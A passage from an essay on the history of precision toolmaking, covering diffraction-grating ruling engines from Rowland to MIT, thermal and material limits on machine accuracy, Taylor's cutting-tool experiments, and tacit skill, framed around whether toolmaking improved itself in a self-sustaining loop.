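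We can study the loop more closely in ruling engines than in a chart of machining accuracy, because the engines' builders left dates and results for each generation and were all trying to make the same thing.

### How accurate a grating has to be

Every groove reflects a little light. In certain directions, light from each groove travels a whole number of wavelengths further than light from the groove before, so the reflections reinforce each other. These directions depend on the wavelength, which is how the grating separates colors. A misplaced groove can change the length of its light's path by up to twice the error in its position. If the last groove is a quarter of a wavelength out, its light may arrive half a wavelength late and cancel the light it should reinforce. For green light, a quarter of a wavelength is about five millionths of an inch.

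Sharp results require more accurate grooves than that. In *The Challenge of the Ruled Grating* (1950), the MIT physicist George Harrison gives the tolerance as a millionth of an inch (25 nm), both between neighbouring grooves and between the first groove and the last. A 12-inch grating with 15,000 grooves to the inch has 180,000 of them, and the engine may take a week or two to rule them all. If the steps in the second half of the grating are longer than those in the first half by a hundred-billionth of an inch, far less than the width of an atom, the error will grow to about a millionth of an inch over those 90,000 steps.

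Resolving power measures how well a grating separates two similar wavelengths. It equals their average wavelength divided by the smallest difference the grating can resolve. Sodium gives off yellow light at 589.0 and 589.6 nm, so a grating that can just separate the two has a resolving power of about 1,000. One with a resolving power of 600,000 can separate wavelengths 0.001 nm apart.

Michelson (1915), in *The Ruling and Performance of a Ten Inch Diffraction Grating*, gives the theoretical value as:

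R = mn

Here n is the number of grooves and m is the order, the number of extra wavelengths that light from one groove travels compared with light from the next. R can't exceed 2l/λ, where l is the width of the ruled area and λ is the wavelength. Crowding more grooves into the same width doesn't raise this limit, so spectroscopists wanted wider gratings.

Width is also a rough measure of the engine's accuracy. The permitted error stays at about a millionth of an inch, so a 6-inch grating requires an accuracy of one part in 6 million and a 12-inch grating requires one part in 12 million.

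### Rowland and Michelson

By 1870 Lewis Rutherfurd, a New York lawyer, had ruled gratings about two inches wide with some 35,000 grooves. Henry Rowland, professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University, took up the problem later in the 1870s, after telling a colleague it shouldn't be very difficult. He finished his first engine in the autumn of 1881, according to Hentschel's *The discovery of the redshift of solar Fraunhofer lines*. By 1883 he had made several 6-inch gratings with more than 90,000 grooves each and resolving powers above 150,000.

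Rowland's main advance was a more accurate screw, which he lapped in a long nut. He described the method in Encyclopædia Britannica's *Screw*, where he recommended two weeks of grinding but warned that mounting the screw was harder than making it. In his own engine, faults in the head of the screw shifted the grooves by up to 1/300,000 of an inch, and the error repeated with every turn. Repeating errors produce false lines, called ghosts, in the spectrum, and Rowland wrote that this one would have ruined every grating if he had not corrected it. He argued that the design had to make up for imperfect workmanship, and he recommended cancelling such errors by moving a guide beside the nut back and forth.

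Albert Michelson, who had measured the metre in wavelengths of light, began work on a larger engine at the University of Chicago in 1900 to rule gratings 14 inches wide. In *Biographical Memoir of Albert Abraham Michelson*, Millikan (1938) recalls that Michelson expected to need a few months, or a few years at most. He took about eight years to produce a good 6-inch grating. He often said he regretted taking up the problem, but he was still working on it when he died in 1931.

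Michelson's 1915 paper describes a grating with about 110,000 grooves ruled across 9.4 inches. Its theoretical resolving power in the sixth order was 660,000. Michelson published a photograph of a green mercury line that showed a resolving power of 450,000, and said the original negative showed about 600,000.

Harrison at first accepted 600,000 as perhaps a world record, but other grating makers protested that nobody could check it. One of Michelson's two large gratings had fallen and shattered, and the other had warped because its blank was too thin. Harrison then gave the record as 400,000. A second Chicago engine, begun in 1910, had reached this figure, and so had John Anderson at Johns Hopkins, using one of Rowland's old engines with a new screw. Michelson himself credited the rebuilt engine's 6¼-inch gratings with "probably 400,000" in 1915. Unless we accept Michelson's disputed 600,000,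 his much larger engine was no better than a rebuilt one from the previous generation.

Michelson did improve the method. Long grinding rounds the threads of a screw, so he stopped when the errors were small and tried above all to keep them constant. He measured them with light before ruling began and built cams to cancel them. But Babcock (1986) explains in *Diffraction gratings at the Mount Wilson Observatory* that some of the errors came from the bearing at the end of the screw and changed over time, so the cams no longer matched them.

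The 20-inch screw for Michelson's engine did not take fifteen years to lap, although Harrison reports that Michelson said so in 1912. Fifteen years of lapping would have had to start by 1897, three years before he began the engine, and the engine had ruled a good grating by about 1908. Harrison thinks Michelson was emphasising how big the engine was. T. J. O'Donnell, who worked on the Chicago engines, told Harrison that two later screws had needed about three months of one man's time, spread over a year. Chicago had developed better lapping methods by then, so Michelson's first screw may have taken longer. Rowland's shorter screws took a month or less.

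If the story were true, a generation would have taken at least fifteen years, the time needed to lap a single part. Harrison thought beginners worried too much about the screw, when it was harder to make the ways that guide the carriage straight and parallel enough.

### Why large gratings were still unsolved in 1950

Harrison wrote in 1950 that no one had managed to make gratings as large and powerful as spectroscopists needed, with a ruled width of at least 12 inches and preferably 15. Rowland's engines, after many repairs, still produced many of the best gratings, but these were no more than seven inches wide. Harrison compared the mood to the world's attitude to flight when the Wright brothers began experimenting, after so many capable people had failed that the problem seemed insoluble.

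The most basic obstacle was that the operator could not see errors while the engine was ruling, only in the finished grating. Rowland needed four days and nights to rule a 6-inch grating, and the result was seldom perfect, although gratings under three inches were easy. Any drift while the engine ran became part of the grating. Each experiment therefore took days or weeks, and the operator could not always tell from a failed one what had gone wrong.

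Longer runs are also more likely to fail. If an engine has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault each day, a three-day run succeeds about 73 per cent of the time and a 14-day run about 23 per cent. Harrison's group later had this problem with a 12-inch grating, which failed six times for six different reasons, according to MIT's *Techniques for Ruling Improved Large Diffraction Gratings*, the group's 1971 report to NASA.

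Other obstacles were physical. A 20-inch Chicago screw, accurate to seven millionths of an inch, was stored during the Second World War with blocks under only its ends. It sagged by about a ten-thousandth of an inch, which caused a repeating error some 40 times too large. Heat was a problem even in later engines, which needed temperatures steady to within hundredths or thousandths of a degree. In one, the laser added to control errors warmed the machine enough to cause new ones, and needed its own cooling.

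The diamond wore down too. A 12-inch grating could require 135,000 feet (about 41 km) of groove, and the grooves changed shape as the point wore. Harrison's echelle, a grating with far fewer and wider grooves, avoided some of this wear. The limit on resolving power depends on the grating's width, so a maker can use a tenth as many grooves without lowering it. A 20-inch echelle would take hours to rule instead of days.

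Builders also lost or withheld what they had learned, so new builders often had to solve problems that others had already solved. Rowland published his method for making screws but not the details of his engine, which his friends described in print after his death. Theodore Schneider, the mechanic who built the engine with him, died in 1901, about a month before Rowland, and roughly ten years passed before Anderson resumed the work. H. J. Grayson, an Australian nurseryman who had made important advances in ruling, left papers that his wife burned within hours of his death. The Chicago workers never published most of their test and design data. Henry Gale, who took over from Michelson, once refused to show the engines to a visiting physicist, apparently because an earlier visitor had published one of Gale's techniques as his own.

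### Correcting the errors during the run

Two groups were trying new approaches in 1950. At Johns Hopkins, John Strong had built an engine designed to minimize the effect of disturbances. Its two screws faced in opposite directions, so the effects of their thermal expansion cancelled. The screws moved the light diamond carriage instead of the heavy mirror, and crooked ways no longer made the grooves fan out. The engine could rule 80,000 grooves in three days. Harrison called it the greatest improvement since Rowland and thought a bigger version might solve the problem, but the first one could rule only six inches.

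Harrison's group at MIT accepted that the machine would make errors and corrected them as it ran. They began in 1948 with parts of an old Chicago engine. Wear and warping had increased its positioning errors to about 600 times the tolerance of a millionth of an inch. An error of that size, about 0.015 mm, was no better than ordinary machining in the 1930s.

The control system compared the movement of the carriage with the turning of the screw. Light reflected from a mirror on the carriage formed interference bands, which passed a detector as the carriage moved and produced an electrical wave. A generator geared to the screw produced another wave. If the carriage moved the right distance for each turn of the screw, the two waves stayed in step. When one fell behind by as little as a fiftieth of a cycle, a motor brought them back into step. The engine could therefore correct errors as small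 as a fifth of a millionth of an inch.

The engine needed both the screw and the light. The screw moved smoothly over short distances, but its errors built up over longer ones. The light was accurate over the whole width, but when the bands occasionally disappeared, the engine had to rely on the screw until they came back.

According to MIT, this machine, the A engine, had ruled gratings up to 10 inches wide by 1955 that were better than any previously available. That date may be slightly early for the full width, because the widest good gratings in 1957 were still eight inches. These had a resolving power of about 600,000, and this time they survived for others to test.

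MIT's report lists the reasons for the success, beginning with a philosophy of "bringing mechanical excellence only to a level readily reached". The group corrected the remaining errors optically and electronically. A second control system kept the carriage from twisting as it moved. The carriage also moved continuously instead of stopping for each groove, which reduced errors from friction and from parts bending and springing back.

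In 1961 the group bought a measuring machine from the Moore Special Tool Company, whose machines NIST later used to test computer correction, and converted it into their next ruling engine, the B engine. They added a diamond carriage and light control, and replaced the mercury lamp with a laser, which could control movement over more than 10 inches. By 1970 the B engine had ruled gratings of up to 8 by 16 inches. By 1969 the C engine, based on a larger Moore machine, had produced gratings of 12 by 15 inches, but they were less accurate and suitable only for lower angles.

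The control system could correct only the errors it measured. The C engine's groove spacing sometimes drifted by up to half a band, about 160 nm, over several hours. The group suspected the straight edge that guided the diamond, because the system tracked the mirror but not sideways movement of the diamond. *Some Ideas On Ruling Engine Control Systems* (Hall, 1981) likewise found that the support for the same engine's diamond carriage might be causing larger errors than heat or air.

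### The gain from each generation

The table shows the engines that set the pace and the yearly increase in ruled width since the previous one.

| Engine | Work began | Date of result | Ruled width | Resolving power | Gain in width per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowland's first | about 1879 | 1883 | 6 inches | over 150,000 | – |
| Michelson's first | 1900 | 1915 | 9.4 inches | 600,000 claimed | 1.4% |
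| MIT's A engine | 1948 | 1955 | 10 inches | about 600,000 | 0.2% |
| MIT's B engine | 1961 | 1970 | 16 inches | – | 3.2% |

From 1883 to 1970 the width grew by an average of 1.1 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it about every 61 years. Resolving power grew faster, by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1883 to 1957. If we accept Michelson's figure of 600,000, all of that growth came before 1915. If we use the agreed figure of 400,000 instead, it grew by 3.1 per cent a year until 1915 and by 1 per cent a year after that.

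Both measures leave out some of the progress. The B engine's gratings had much weaker ghosts and less stray light than the A engine's, and they worked at steeper angles, where an error in groove position does more harm. Even so, the improvement was far slower than the 12 per cent a year on Taniguchi's chart, and slower than the 3.4 per cent for milling machines. Rowland had started from a very high level, as his gratings already required errors to be kept to tens of nanometres, while the best gauge blocks of 1900 were accurate to only about 1,000 nm.

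The generations did not get steadily shorter either. Rowland took about four years to get from the start of work to the result in the table, Michelson took 15, the A engine took seven and the B engine took nine. The results came 32, 40 and 15 years apart. Much of the 40-year gap passed before anyone at MIT began work, so its length partly reflects when people took up the problem.

The width of single gratings grew fast from 1955 to 1970, but that growth did not continue. Laser Focus World's *Replication produces 840-mm diffraction grating* (1995) describes a record-sized grating for the European Southern Observatory, made by joining two 400 mm pieces, each about as wide as the 16-inch gratings of 1970. In 1950 the 200-inch telescope at Palomar in California had similarly received four smaller gratings side by side, because it needed a larger one than anyone could rule.

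Makers kept improving the spacing of the grooves. *Large Diffraction Grating Ruling Engine With Nanometer Digital Control System* (Loewen, Wiley and Portas, 1987) describes fitting the B engine with digital controls. Its gratings then showed no detectable ghosts, which implied that the repeating error was below 0.5 nm, a fiftieth of Harrison's tolerance.

### Self-improvement or rescue from outside?

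A grating can't rule another grating, so the loop depended on the parts, experience and ideas that builders passed on. MIT inherited Michelson's parts, and its B and C engines drew on experience with the A engine. Methods of correcting errors also developed within the trade. Rowland cancelled a repeating error with a moving guide, Michelson measured his engine's errors in advance and filed cams to match, and Harrison measured and corrected errors continuously.

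However, Michelson had already thought of the last step. In 1915 he wrote that ruling by light waves was one of the first methods he had tried and that he was keeping it in reserve. According to Babcock, control by light had to wait for a lamp with a pure enough colour, which William Meggers developed using a single isotope of mercury. Harrison had such a lamp by 1950. He also needed light detectors, amplifiers and motors that could respond to tiny errors for days at a time, and the B engine needed a laser. None of these came from better ruling engines. The A engine is the clearest case, because it ruled better gratings even though its mechanical parts had become much worse since Chicago made them.

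For 8-inch gratings, mechanical improvement alone could match what MIT had achieved with electronics. The Mount Wilson Observatory in California built a large engine in the 1910s that proved too unstable, then a smaller one between 1929 and 1934. Its workers repeatedly heated and cooled the iron base for two years to make it stable, and kept improving the machine into the 1950s. In 1956 a tester at the University of Michigan measured one of its 8-inch gratings and found a resolving power of 676,000, against a theoretical maximum of 679,000. The observatory did not add control by light until 1959. There is no comparable mechanical success at 16 inches.

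The Moore machines show that toolmaking did contribute, since by the 1960s MIT could buy a commercial machine that needed relatively little correction. The larger machine arrived with a repeating error of about 1,600 nm, which new bearings reduced to under 320 nm. This was still up to 12 times the tolerance, but a far better starting point than the worn A engine.

The ruling engines probably improved slowly on their own, and most of the jump to 16 inches probably came from optics and electronics. The faster growth after 1955 is therefore not an example of self-sustaining acceleration, which requires outside inputs to stay fixed. If we counted lamps, lasers and electronics as part of the loop, we would also be counting the thousands of people who worked on them.

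## Materials, heat and wear as limits

A ruling engine could fail because its screw had sagged in storage, its frame had warmed by a fraction of a degree or its diamond had worn blunt. Metal bends under its own weight, expands as it warms and wears as it rubs, so a machine's material limits its accuracy however good the design is.

Toolmakers can get around a limit set by materials, heat or wear in two ways. They can switch to a material without the problem, such as an alloy that hardly expands, or keep the material and compensate for its error, as MIT's ruling engine did with light. If neither works, the limit is hard. Toolmakers can often do the compensating themselves, but a better material may have to come from a chemist or a steelmaker, in which case the loop is held up until someone outside it supplies one.

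### The arithmetic of heat

When a bar warms up, its length changes by:

ΔL = α L ΔT

Here L is the length, ΔT is the change in temperature and α (alpha) is the fraction by which the material grows per degree. For steel, α is about 11.5 millionths per degree Celsius, so a one-metre bar grows by about 11.5 µm for each degree it warms. The table uses typical values for four materials.

| Material | Growth of a 1 m bar per °C | Change in temperature that causes a 1 µm error | Change that causes a 10 nm error |
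|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 23 µm | 0.04 °C | 0.0004 °C |
| Steel | 11.5 µm | 0.09 °C | 0.0009 °C |
| Invar, an alloy of iron and nickel | about 1.2 µm | 0.8 °C | 0.008 °C |
| Glass ceramic | under 0.05 µm | over 20 °C | over 0.2 °C |

Geng, Tong and Jiang report in *Review of geometric error measurement and compensation techniques of ultra-precision machine tools* that the most accurate machines normally run in rooms held within half a degree of 20 °C, and that one recent system holds the air around the work to within 0.05 °C. If a one-metre steel bar followed the air temperature exactly, its length could still vary by almost 0.6 µm either way in that system. This is good enough for an error of 1 µm, but 10 nm would require control nearly 60 times finer, to about a thousandth of a degree, which no workshop achieves. A heavy casting helps because it warms too slowly to follow brief changes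 in the air, but it can take hours to settle.

Workshops usually aim for 20 °C because an international committee agreed in 1931 that an object's length means its length at that temperature. Many workshops are warmer and still measure accurately enough. *International Status of Thermal Error Research* (Bryan, 1967) explains that a steel part and a steel scale expand together, so most of the error cancels. With an aluminium part it doesn't, and someone has to calculate a correction.

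A correction for thermal expansion is only as accurate as the expansion coefficient α, which varies with the alloy and its heat treatment. Bryan puts the uncertainty in α at 5 per cent or more for gauge steel and up to 25 per cent for other materials. A one-metre steel bar is about 57 µm longer at 25 °C than at 20 °C, so a 5 per cent uncertainty in α leaves the corrected length uncertain by nearly 3 µm. Reducing that to 10 nm would require keeping the bar within 0.02 °C of 20 °C.

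### How much of the error comes from heat

James Bryan, an engineer at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, asked specialists in several countries how serious heat-related error was. Janez Peklenik, a professor at Birmingham, replied that heat might cause between 40 and 70 per cent of the error. A. Mottu, of a Geneva instrument company, put the share at 50 to 60 per cent for precision parts. Peklenik's range was an impression from his own experience, not a survey result, though later papers often repeat it as an established fact.

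Bryan updated the review in 1990, and Mayr, Jedrzejewski and colleagues updated it again in *Thermal issues in machine tools* (2012), where they write that temperature can cause up to 75 per cent of the geometrical error in a machined part. *Generalising the Machine Tool Integrated Inverse Multilateration Method* (Egaña, Mutilba and colleagues, 2025) cites the same review for a range of 60 to 75 per cent, which sounds more like a typical value than a maximum. *Progress and Perspectives on Thermal Design Methods of Machine Tools* (2026) still calls thermal error a primary bottleneck.

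Heat's share of machine error has apparently not fallen since 1967, but the thermal error itself has shrunk as machines have become more accurate. For example, if a machine's total error falls from 10 µm to 1 µm and heat causes 60 per cent of it throughout, the thermal error falls from 6 µm to 0.6 µm.

Some remedies were cheap. Bryan reports that the Prague engineer J. Tlusty measured 210 mm holes that an automatic grinding machine had made in 15 parts. The sizes rose and fell with the temperature of the coolant, which was splashing onto the grinding wheel's slide and warming it. A sheet-metal guard reduced the scatter from about 0.030 mm to about 0.006 mm. By contrast, American firms were spending as much as a million dollars on temperature control at a single site.

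A computer can also cancel thermal errors if someone can measure or predict them. Egaña and colleagues put a laser tracker, an instrument that measures distances to reflectors, in the spindles of two large machines in ordinary workshops. It mapped each machine's errors every 40 to 50 minutes as the temperature drifted. But the tracker's uncertainty was 10 µm plus 0.4 µm per metre of distance, so it could not have guided a correction to within 1 µm.

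Thermal distortion is hard to predict because heat spreads unevenly. Mayr and colleagues describe machines in which the tool drifts one way as some parts of the machine warm up, then drifts back as the heat reaches others. *Progress and Perspectives on Thermal Design Methods of Machine Tools* argues that designers have concentrated on reducing distortion and neglected its pattern. A machine that always bends by 10 µm in the same way may be easier to correct than one that bends by 5 µm in a different way each day.

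### Materials that keep their length

Clockmakers compensated for heat before low-expansion alloys existed. A pendulum clock runs slow in warm weather because the pendulum gets longer. In 1726 the English clockmaker John Harrison hung the weight from a grid of steel and brass rods, arranged so that the expanding steel lowered the weight and the expanding brass raised it to offset the change. Brass expands about 1.65 times as much as steel, so a pendulum one metre long needs about 2.5 metres of steel and 1.5 metres of brass, divided into rods that sit side by side.

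Invar made such arrangements unnecessary for many purposes. The physicist Charles Édouard Guillaume discovered the alloy in 1896 at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, while looking for a cheaper metal for standards of length. He needed accurate instruments to notice how little it expanded when heated, so precision measurement contributed to the discovery. The knowledge of how to melt and mix the metals came from steelmaking.

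Glass companies developed glass ceramics from the 1950s onwards for products such as cookware and telescope mirrors. These materials contain tiny crystals that shrink as they warm, set in a glass that expands, so they work on much the same principle as Harrison's pendulum. Machine tools shape glass ceramics but did not help to invent them. Geng and colleagues describe a grinding machine from Cranfield University that shapes glass-ceramic mirror segments 1.45 metres across for a giant telescope.

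Builders rarely make a whole machine from these materials, which are expensive and, in the case of glass ceramics, brittle. Mayr and colleagues list Invar, glass ceramic and carbon-fibre plastic as the traditional materials for reference objects. A probe in the machine touches the reference object at intervals, and any apparent change in the object's size or position shows how far the machine has drifted. An ordinary iron machine can therefore benefit from the stability of a better material while using only a small piece of it. Many makers of ultra-precision machines now prefer natural or synthetic granite for the base, since it damps vibration better than cast iron and costs less to assemble.

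Hardened steel gauge blocks can change length even at a constant temperature, because their crystals keep rearranging for years after hardening. If a 25 mm block grew by one part in a million each year, its calibration would be out of date after a year, because the growth of 0.025 µm would equal the uncertainty of the best American calibrations in 1935. The National Bureau of Standards developed more stable blocks in 1960 and 1961, and Swyt names their better material and shape as a main reason calibrations later improved.

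Experiments on the stability of steel are slow. If a better steel drifts by only a tenth as much, a 25 mm block changes by 0.0025 µm a year. The drift would take about ten years to equal a measurement uncertainty of 0.025 µm, and about three years to equal today's 0.008 µm. Longer blocks show the drift sooner and heating can speed up the ageing, but a better lathe would barely shorten a test of how a steel behaves over ten years at room temperature.

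### Taylor's cutting experiments

Cutting metal also heats the edge of the tool, and hot carbon steel softens and soon wears away. Until the 1860s almost all cutting tools were plain carbon steel. The best of it came from a process that the clockmaker Benjamin Huntsman developed in the eighteenth century to make more uniform clock springs. In 1868 the British steelmaker Robert Mushet found that steel with added tungsten and manganese became extremely hard when it cooled in air, and that tools made from it needed less sharpening.

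In 1880 Frederick Taylor, foreman of the machine shop at the Midvale Steel Works in Pennsylvania, began experiments to find the best speeds and tool shapes for cutting steel. *An Interpretive Review of 20th Century US Machining and Grinding Research* (Merchant and Moehring, 2003) reports that Taylor expected to need no more than six months. The work took 26 years. According to Taylor's book, *The Principles of Scientific Management*, his team recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments on ten specially equipped machines, cut more than 800,000 pounds (about 360 tonnes) of metal into chips and spent between $150,000 and $200,000.

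In the basic experiment, the team made several identical tools and ran each for 20 minutes, a little faster than the last, until they found the speed that completely ruined a tool in that time. They then changed one variable, such as the depth of the cut, and started again. Twelve variables affected this speed, and *The Principles of Scientific Management* explains that holding eleven of them constant was far harder than studying the twelfth.

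Taylor took about 14 years to settle on this test. *Machine Work Study* (2020), which reproduces parts of his 1906 paper, includes his list of mistakes. Shorter runs gave erratic results, and runs of 30 or 40 minutes used up too much of each forging. He spent six months judging tools by whether they had discoloured, which proved a poor guide. He concluded that, with the methods he had by 1906, he could have learned everything in four or five years.

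Cutting accounts for only part of the 26 years. At 20 minutes each, 50,000 experiments would have taken about 16,700 hours, or less than seven years on one machine running 50 hours a week. Much of the remaining time went to learning how to experiment.

Taylor's best-known result relates cutting speed to the life of the tool:

V Tⁿ = C

Here V is the cutting speed, T is the tool's life in minutes and C depends on the other cutting conditions. For steel, n is about 1/8. A tool that lasts 20 minutes at one speed lasts about nine minutes at a speed 10 per cent higher and about five seconds at twice the speed. A workshop could therefore gain very little speed by accepting faster tool wear. To cut much faster, it had to cool the tool or find a better steel.

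In 1883 Frederick Taylor found that a heavy stream of water on the chip let tools cut 30 to 40 per cent faster. Between 1898 and 1900, he and the metallurgist Maunsel White began the development of high-speed steel by heating tungsten steels almost to their melting point before cooling them. Metalworkers had always believed such temperatures ruined steel, according to Charles Simcoe's history in Advanced Materials & Processes (2014). But the treated tools did two to four times as much work as others, and kept cutting even when their points glowed dull red.

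Tungsten steel had already existed for 30 years, so the delay was mainly in discovering how to treat it. The steelmaker J. A. Mathews surveyed the tool steels in use in 1901 and found that high-speed steels seemed to have come from several sources at almost the same time.

High-speed steel depended on machine tools for its development more than any other material in this history. Metallurgists supplied the alloy, but Taylor could find out how well it performed only by cutting huge quantities of metal, and he insisted that reliable results required a large and expensive machine. His early tests used a boring mill driven by the same engine as the rest of the shop, so he had to change the speed of the whole shop to set the speed of one tool. Everyone else had to work around his tests for more than two years. After 1894 his test machines had electric motors, which came from outside the toolmaking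 trade.

### Machines for the new tools

Lathes of the 1890s were too light to use all the speed and force that high-speed steel could withstand. Perrigo writes in *Improving The Design Of Machines* that manufacturers at once began to build much heavier and stronger lathes, and that workshops had to decide how to strengthen or rebuild their older but still serviceable machines. Midvale had started earlier, after Taylor discovered in 1883 that pushing a very dull tool along the work took as much force as driving the cut. From then on, the firm bought machines with far more feeding power than standard models.

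Better steel led to better machines, which could make parts for their successors more quickly. It did not directly make those parts more accurate, and it sped up the whole loop less than it sped up cutting. Suppose cutting takes 30 per cent of the time needed to build a lathe, and casting, scraping, fitting and testing take the rest. Cutting three times as fast then shortens the job by only 20 per cent. Faster cutting also releases more heat each minute, which makes thermal errors harder to control.

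For decades, machine tools limited what cemented carbide could do. The material consists of very hard grains of tungsten carbide in a softer metal such as cobalt. The German lamp industry developed it in the 1920s as a cheaper replacement for the diamond dies used to draw tungsten wire. It could cut much faster than high-speed steel, but it was brittle and chipped if the machine shook, so its first users mostly kept to light finishing cuts. American Machinist's *60 years of challenge and change* reports that American factories still relied mainly on high-speed steel during the Second World War. Carbide came much closer to its potential in the 1970s, about half a century after its invention, when numerically controlled machines were faster and more rigid.

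Instrument makers were already ruling lines with diamond points in the nineteenth century, but diamond turning to a few tens of nanometres also required very smooth bearings, laser measurement and steady temperatures. Even on such machines, a diamond that can cut many aluminium or copper mirrors wears out quickly on steel, because its carbon dissolves readily into hot iron. A sharper diamond would not solve this, so manufacturers usually make the part from a softer metal or grind the steel instead.

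### The size of atoms

The spacing of atoms is the one limit here that no new material can remove, because the atoms in all solids are a few tenths of a nanometre (nm) apart. Swyt describes a measurement of the smallest step on a particular silicon surface, which is one layer of atoms high. The step was 0.304 nm, with an uncertainty of 0.008 nm. A polisher can't remove only part of that layer's thickness.

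Chip lithography already aligns the printed layers of a chip to within about 1 nm. Fewer than two more halvings would bring that error down to one silicon step, which would take about nine to 14 years at one halving every five to eight years.

A surface's average error can still be smaller than one atomic step, as with the 0.1 nm required of lithography mirrors. A silicon surface that was perfectly flat except for one extra layer of atoms covering about 12 per cent of it would have a root-mean-square error of 0.1 nm. The mirrors are not silicon crystals, but the same reasoning applies. An average this small is sufficient for them because the light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and responds to the average over many atoms.

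A machine can move an entire mirror or wafer by a hundredth of an atom's width if its sensors and motors are fine enough. Geng and colleagues note that the control systems of modern ultra-precision machines measure position in steps of picometres. Chipmakers could therefore align layers to better than 0.3 nm, although the edges of the printed lines would still be rough at the scale of atoms.

Most toolmakers are far from this limit. An error of 1 µm is more than 3,000 silicon steps, so it could be halved nearly 12 more times. Heat can cause an error of that size, since a one-metre steel part grows by more than 1 µm when it warms by 0.1 °C.

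## Skill that could not be written down

A workshop can have stable steel, a steady temperature and an accurate reference, and still do poor work if nobody there knows how to use them. Whitworth's published method for making three flat plates takes about a page to explain, but the Japanese equipment maker Nikon says hand scraping takes ten years or more to master. Someone who has read the page still has to learn how hard to push the scraper and how much metal each stroke will remove.

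Tacit skill is ability that practitioners have but cannot fully put into written instructions. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). Tacit skill matters for a self-improving loop because better tools may do little to help people learn it faster. A publisher can send a drawing to a hundred workshops at once, but someone who learns by watching and practising needs an expert to watch and may need years.

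### Secrets, missing notes and tacit skill

The sociologist Harry Collins uses a wider definition in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). It covers anything that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot, or did not, set out in words, diagrams or formulae. He divides this knowledge into five kinds.

| Kind | Why the written account lacks it |
|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it secret, or the journal has no room for it |
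| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise the learner needs to hear it, and the learner doesn't know to ask |
| Ostensive | People can point to it or feel it, but words and pictures don't convey it |
| Unrecognised | The expert does it without realising that it matters |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their own language |

Secrecy and lost notes are different problems from tacit skill. Henry Gale could have shown his visitor the Chicago ruling engines but chose not to, and lost notes contained knowledge that someone had managed to write down. If a willing expert with unlimited time and paper could have written instructions that a stranger could follow, the knowledge was only secret or unrecorded. Tacit skill can become possible to write down over time, since experts often learn to explain what they do as they understand it better.

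### The ringing of sapphire

Collins applies these categories to a measurement of sapphire's quality factor, Q, that laboratories outside Russia failed to repeat for about 20 years. Q measures how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away. Physicists were considering sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors because mirrors with a high Q add less noise.

Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Until the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷, although groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried. If a crystal vibrates 40,000 times a second, its ringing takes about 37 minutes to fall to half its strength at the Russian value, and less than five at the lower one.

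To measure Q, the experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and tracks the decay of the ringing with a laser. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes Q look too low. The Russians had published the method, including the advice to put a film of fat, such as pork fat, between the thread and the crystal.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. A Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high value. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it without getting above about 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said.

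He came back in 1999 with another crystal, and in mid-June, after one more week of work, the group measured a Q above 10⁸. By September, a member of the Glasgow group had repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present, according to Collins (2000), the working version of the study.

The Glasgow group had been hanging the crystal on steel piano wire, while Checkhov used fine silk thread, which he sometimes greased by running it across the bridge of his nose. His thread was also much shorter, which made it less likely to absorb the vibration. For trial runs, he halved the time spent pumping out air so he could do more of them. The Glasgow group's leader thought the main lesson was patience. His group used to accept a value once several runs agreed, but Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

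Most of this could have been written down, since it fits in a paragraph. Much of it went unmentioned because of mismatched salience, meaning that the Russians had no reason to think anyone needed to hear it. The right amount of grease was harder to describe. One experimenter judged it by looking at the band of grease on the crystal, and could say only that there was a feel for what was enough.

Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. Other factors may have contributed, since Western physicists had few ties with Russian laboratories and some suspected that the Russians had special crystals. The visits kept the Glasgow group trying by convincing them that the result was real before they had seen it themselves. Personal contact was not the only route to the result. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported repeating it independently, with a tungsten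 wire.

### Mechanics and mills in England

If skill passes mainly from person to person, new machinery should spread first in places that already have skilled people. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) tested this across the 41 counties of England. Its main outcome was the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831 and 1851, after machines had transformed the industry.

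To estimate how many mechanics each county had trained before then, they used the 1851 census, which lists occupations by age. They counted the men in their sixties who were mechanics or toolmakers, by county of birth. Most of these men would have started training at about 14, in the late 1790s.

In the working version of the paper, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) estimate that a county with a 10 per cent larger share of mechanics had about a 20 per cent larger share of textile workers in 1831. Low farm wages in the 1760s also predicted higher textile employment. Skill, wages and access to markets together accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation between counties. Gloucestershire dominated the woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics, and it lost its place to West Yorkshire.

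Literacy, the number of local banks and distance from coal added almost nothing to the predictions. The evidence on literacy is weak, because it was measured by the share of convicts who could read and write, and the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as strong as that of mechanical skill. In metalworking, by contrast, distance from coal predicted employment and mechanical skill added nothing.

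The textile industry was already growing by the 1790s, so the mills could have created the mechanics instead of the other way round. Kelly and colleagues therefore also predicted each county's skill from what it cost to apprentice a boy to a watchmaker between 1750 and 1780. Low fees suggest that many masters were competing for apprentices. The estimated effect of skill stayed about the same. *The Last Crusade*, an online review of the published article, objects that the number of masters might itself have depended on trade or on early textile growth. It also points out that a comparison of English counties can't show why Britain industrialised before France.

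The evidence about toolmaking is indirect, because the study measures employment in textiles, not the accuracy of tools. Cotton machinery contained rollers, spindles and gears that only skilled metalworkers could make, so mills plausibly grew up near them. But the supply of skilled metalworkers may have affected where mills were built without affecting how many there were. If every county had trained twice as many mechanics, the differences between counties would have been the same, and the data don't show how much faster tools would have improved.

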